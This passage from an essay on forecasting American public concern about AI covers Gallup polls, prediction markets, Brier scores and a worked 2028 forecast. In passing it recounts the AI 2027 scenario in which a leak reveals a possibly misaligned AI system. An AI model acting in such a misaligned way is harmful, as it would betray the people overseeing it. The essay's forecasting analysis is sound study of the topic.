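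People who believe in short timelines can also avoid the mistake. Eli Lifland reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that two of his co-authors on *AI 2027*, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, came 16th and 41st out of 413. The team's staff did particularly well on the Gallup question because they expected a slower rise than most participants. Lifland decided how the questions resolved, so he kept his own name off the leaderboard.

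Smaller groups answered the same question, and they were closer but still too high.

| Forecasters | When | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2025 survey, 317 people | Around the start of 2025 | 2% |
| Manifold, a handful of traders using play money | December 2024 | Just over 1% |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site, 4 people | Early 2025 | 1.35% |
| Metaculus, 10 people from Harvard's AI Safety Student Team | February 2025 | 1.24% |
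| **Result** | **End of 2025** | **0.625%** |

Some survey participants also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Epoch AI found that 73% of the 111 valid ranges contained it, compared with 58% for the revenue question. Many people who were wrong about salience had therefore allowed for the error in their ranges. But all 111 ranges concern a single outcome, so they provide little evidence of how well these forecasters would do on other questions about public opinion.

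### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is a common way to score yes-or-no forecasts. It is the average of

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

In December 2025, Manifold's *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup* listed three related markets on whether 1%, 2% or 5% of Americans would name technology in a Gallup poll before the end of the year. Gallup's published figure reached 1% that month and went no higher.

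| Threshold | Traders' probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 1 | 0.608 |
| 2% | 12% | 0 | 0.014 |
| 5% | 11% | 0 | 0.012 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.21** |

This is only slightly better than saying 50% every time. Nearly all the error comes from the first market, where the traders were too sceptical. But Gallup rounds 0.5% up to 1%, and 0.5% of a 1,000-person sample is five people. If the figure had been just under 0.5%, Gallup would have printed an asterisk and the score would have been 0.025, which looks excellent. A score based on a few questions about the same poll can depend almost entirely on luck.

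The probabilities are also implausible together. A 12% chance of a result of at least 2% and an 11% chance of at least 5% leave only a 1% chance of anything in between. Anyone who expected a jump past 2% should have thought it much more likely than that to stop at 3% or 4%. Traders with real money at stake would have more reason to correct this.

### Forecasts for 2026 and 2028

In June 2025, Metaculus opened a question on what share of Americans would name AI or technology as the top problem in January 2028. The central estimate fell from 19.3% in August 2025, with 136 forecasters, to 11.7% by July 2026, with 96. Some of the fall may be due to forecasters leaving the question rather than changing their minds. Forecasters who argued for a lower estimate pointed out that technology had stayed below 0.5% for years, and that only 9% of respondents named even inflation, although they could name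 several problems.

A share of 19.3% would have ranked AI second in Gallup's September 2026 results, behind only the government and poor leadership, and a share of 11.7% would have ranked it third, just ahead of the economy in general. These are bold forecasts, because AI's share was still 1% in October.

The AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra made a more modest forecast for December 2026. Her median was 2%, with a 20% chance of 1% or less and a 20% chance of 7% or more. The October result is at the bottom of that range, and Gallup's December poll will settle the forecast. Her forecast on the 2025 question had also been somewhat too high.

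Traders on Manifold's play-money markets have bet on whether AI will be at least as big a political issue as abortion in 2028. In November 2025, they put the chance at 70%, or 61% if measured by funding and 57% if measured by Gallup's most-important-problem poll. The Gallup estimate had been 51% in December 2024. It rose to 67% by February 2026 and was back at 60% in May.

The Gallup version is a much easier test for AI than it sounds, because hardly anyone names abortion either. In September 2026 abortion and technology were both at 1%, and in four of the first nine months of that year Gallup's published figure for technology was at least as high as abortion's. If the market counts the technology row, it could resolve "yes" in 2028 even if concern about AI doesn't increase.

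Manifold's *Will AI be among the top 5 most important issues for voters* uses another kind of Gallup poll, in which people rate each issue on a list. It resolves yes if AI is among the five issues that the most people call "extremely" or "very" important before the 2028 election. About 50 traders had bet on it. They put the probability at 66% in February 2026, 73% in April and 64% in May, which are large swings for a question about an election more than two years away.

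| Question | What settles it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Share naming technology, December 2026 | Gallup's open question | 2% (Cotra alone, early 2026) |
| Share naming AI or technology, January 2028 | Gallup's open question | 11.7% (Metaculus, 96 people, July 2026) |
| AI at least level with abortion, 2028 | Gallup's open question | 60% chance (Manifold, play money, May 2026) |
| AI among voters' top five issues, 2028 | Gallup ratings of a list of issues | 64% chance (Manifold, play money, May 2026) |

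### How the wording decides the answer

The last two rows show why resolution criteria matter. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an Associated Press-NORC poll from October 2026. The poll found that 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Gallup's poll the same month, 1% named technology.

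People in the AP-NORC poll could call every goal important, whereas respondents in Gallup's September poll gave an average of about 1.33 answers. AI could therefore rise from thirtieth to fourth in everyone's own ranking while Gallup's figure for AI stayed near zero. A further small rise in the rankings could then push that figure up quickly.

A ranking of issues would show the earlier part of that rise. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 Americans in January and placed AI 29th out of 39 issues, but found that its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. Cotra called the Gallup figure an awkward measure and said she would prefer to forecast AI's median rank, but she knew of no regular poll that reported it.

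Vague terms make forecasts even harder to score. Metaculus opened *When will concern about artificial intelligence go mainstream in the United States* in May 2023. In mid-2025, its 73 forecasters had a median date of 26 April 2026, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from July 2025 to October 2027. The median date has passed, but it is unclear whether the question has resolved. If "mainstream" means that most Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, that was true by August 2023, and the median date was almost three years too late. If it means that 5% name AI in Gallup's poll, that hadn't happened by October 2026, and the median date was too early.

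Forecasts about causes are hard to grade even when the events are clear. The State of AI Report, an annual review, predicted that opposition to data centres would spread across the United States and sway some elections in 2026. The report graded this prediction "Partial". Local votes against data centres make the spread of opposition easy to confirm, but nobody can observe how a particular race would have gone without the issue. A better forecast would have named the races and an exit-poll question to grade it by.

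### What *AI 2027* predicted about opinion

Kokotajlo and colleagues, who said they aimed for predictive accuracy, also made predictions about the public in *AI 2027*. In their scenario for late 2026, many people fear that the next AI systems will take their jobs, and 10,000 people attend a protest against AI in Washington.

The fear of job losses grew in 2026, but the prediction deserves little credit because "many people" could describe almost any result, and many already had this fear when it was made. The broader claim that AI is unpopular also held up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* reports that 26% of voters felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative.

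The prediction of a protest is specific enough to be proved wrong, and so far it seems to have been wrong. No anti-AI protest in Washington appears to have come close to 10,000 people by early December, and the autumn's best-known march was in London. The London marchers were protesting about the risk of extinction, whereas the scenario mentions its protest straight after the fear for jobs. Much of the opposition in 2026 was to data centres, which the passage doesn't mention. The scenario was roughly right about the mood but less accurate about what people would do about it.

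A harder test comes in October 2027. By then in the scenario, a leak has revealed that OpenBrain's newest system may be misaligned, and 20% of Americans name AI as the most important problem. Four months after *AI 2027* came out, Metaculus forecasters predicted 19.3% for January 2028. Some of them had probably read the scenario, but the similar numbers don't show that they based their forecasts on it. If the real figure is 2% in October 2027, that will count against the scenario as written, but mostly because the superhuman system won't exist yet and the leak won't have happened, so it won't show how people would react to them.

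### A worked forecast for January 2028

A forecast is easier to criticise when each assumption has its own number. The question here is whether at least 5% of Americans will name AI or technology in Gallup's January 2028 poll, about 1.1 years after early December 2026.

In Gallup's January 2026 results, 24 problems other than technology were at 1% or less. By September, only war in the Middle East had reached 5% in any month. Fuel prices came next, with a peak of 4%. This gives a starting rate of one in 24, or about 4%, although with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 21%.

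The exception followed a major event, so this forecast should treat issues with and without such an event separately. None of the other 23 issues reached 5%. A standard correction for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which puts the chance of reaching 5% at 1 in 25, or 4%, rather than zero.

Technology's share averaged 0.38% at the end of 2024 and 0.625% at the end of 2025, and was 1% from August to October 2026. That is growth of roughly 60% a year, though rounding makes this figure very uncertain. At that pace the share would be about 1.8% in January 2028. To reach 5% by then, it would have to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. The upward trend and the longer period are reasons to put the probability of reaching 5% above 4%, but the share is still far enough from 5% that 4% is a reasonable central estimate if no major event occurs.

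**A further focusing event.** If such events happen independently at a steady rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

The July attack on Hugging Face doesn't count as a major event, because technology was only at 1% afterwards. A major event has to affect many Americans directly, as a long failure of hospital systems or a sudden wave of layoffs would. By that definition, there has arguably been none in the four years since ChatGPT's release. Even at a rate of 0.75 events a year, there would be a 5% chance of none in that time. The rate is probably rising because AI systems now do more without supervision, and 0.3 a year is a reasonable guess. At that rate, the chance of at least one event by January 2028 is 1 − e^(−0.33), or 28%.

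The share of Gallup respondents who named war in the Middle East rose from below 0.5% in February 2026 to 8% in April, fell to 3% in July and was back at 7% in September. It was 5% or more in five of the seven months from March to September. An AI disaster might be over much sooner than a war, and Gallup would probably count people who blamed AI for losing their jobs under unemployment. So suppose that an event would have a 35% chance of leaving AI at 5% or more in Gallup's January 2028 poll.

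Together these give

0.28 × 0.35 + 0.72 × 0.04 = 0.13

or a 13% chance. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Forecast, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major events a year (λ) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 7% to 21% |
| Chance of 5% or more after an event | 20% | 35% | 50% | 8% to 17% |
| Chance of 5% or more with no event | 1% | 4% | 8% | 11% to 16% |

The forecast depends most on the rate of major events, which is also the assumption with the least evidence. It is 3% with all three assumptions at their low values and 32% with all three at their high values. For the Gallup figure itself, the central forecast is about 2%, with an 80% range of very roughly 0.5% to 6%.

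This is far below the forecast on Metaculus, where a central estimate of 11.7% implies more than a 50% chance of at least 5%. To get a similar answer here, someone would have to expect about one major event a year and an 80% chance that its effect lasts, which gives 55%. A person who thinks AI will replace millions of workers in 2027 could reasonably expect both. But the 2025 survey is a reason for caution, because the participants who gave the highest forecasts for public attention also expected job losses and safety fears to increase that attention.

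The forecast also depends on the date. If the question were whether AI would reach 5% in any month of 2027, a spike that faded by the summer would count. Allowing for this by raising the chance after an event from 35% to 60% gives a forecast of about 20%.

### What nobody seems to be forecasting

There seem to be no public forecasts of whether schools will teach students about losing control of AI, how many teachers already do, or what share of news about AI risk will concern extinction. Education is the largest gap, since lessons reach students who would never look for an essay about AI. These forecasts are probably missing because forecasters lack regular data. Gallup publishes a new number nearly every month for free, but nobody regularly counts lessons. Epoch AI similarly suggests that forecasters may have done worse on AI's effects in general partly because they had less good data to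 extrapolate from.

Public documents could settle the following two questions without a new survey.

**Before 1 January 2030, will California, Texas, Florida, New York or Pennsylvania adopt school standards that cover loss of human control over AI?** The answer is yes if the education board or department of any of these states adopts a standard, for any grade up to the twelfth, that lists loss of human control over AI or human extinction from AI as something students should learn about. Optional lesson plans, mentions in an introduction and rules for classroom software don't count. Florida's requirement that staff be able to disable an AI product is a classroom software rule, so it doesn't count.

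The probability should start low because climate change took 34 years to go from a prominent scientific warning to inclusion in the national template for science standards. It should still be above zero because many states are now writing their first guidance on AI, and adding a line to a new document is easier than revising an old one.

**Will any regular Lincoln-Douglas debate topic in the 2027–28 or 2028–29 season be about AGI or losing control of AI?** The answer is yes if the official wording includes "artificial general intelligence" or refers to AI escaping human control or causing human extinction. "Superintelligence" alone doesn't count, because in a topic written in 2027 it might mean ordinary AI, as it does when President Trump uses it.

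One of the 88 regular topics up to 2025–26 would have met this rule. With eight topics over two seasons, the starting probability is 1 − (87/88)^8, or about 9%. If only the six seasons from 2020–21 are counted, when AI was a more familiar subject, the rate is one topic in 24 and the probability is 29%. The association publishes each season's candidate topics in June, so by the summer of 2028 forecasters would know whether a "yes" was still possible.
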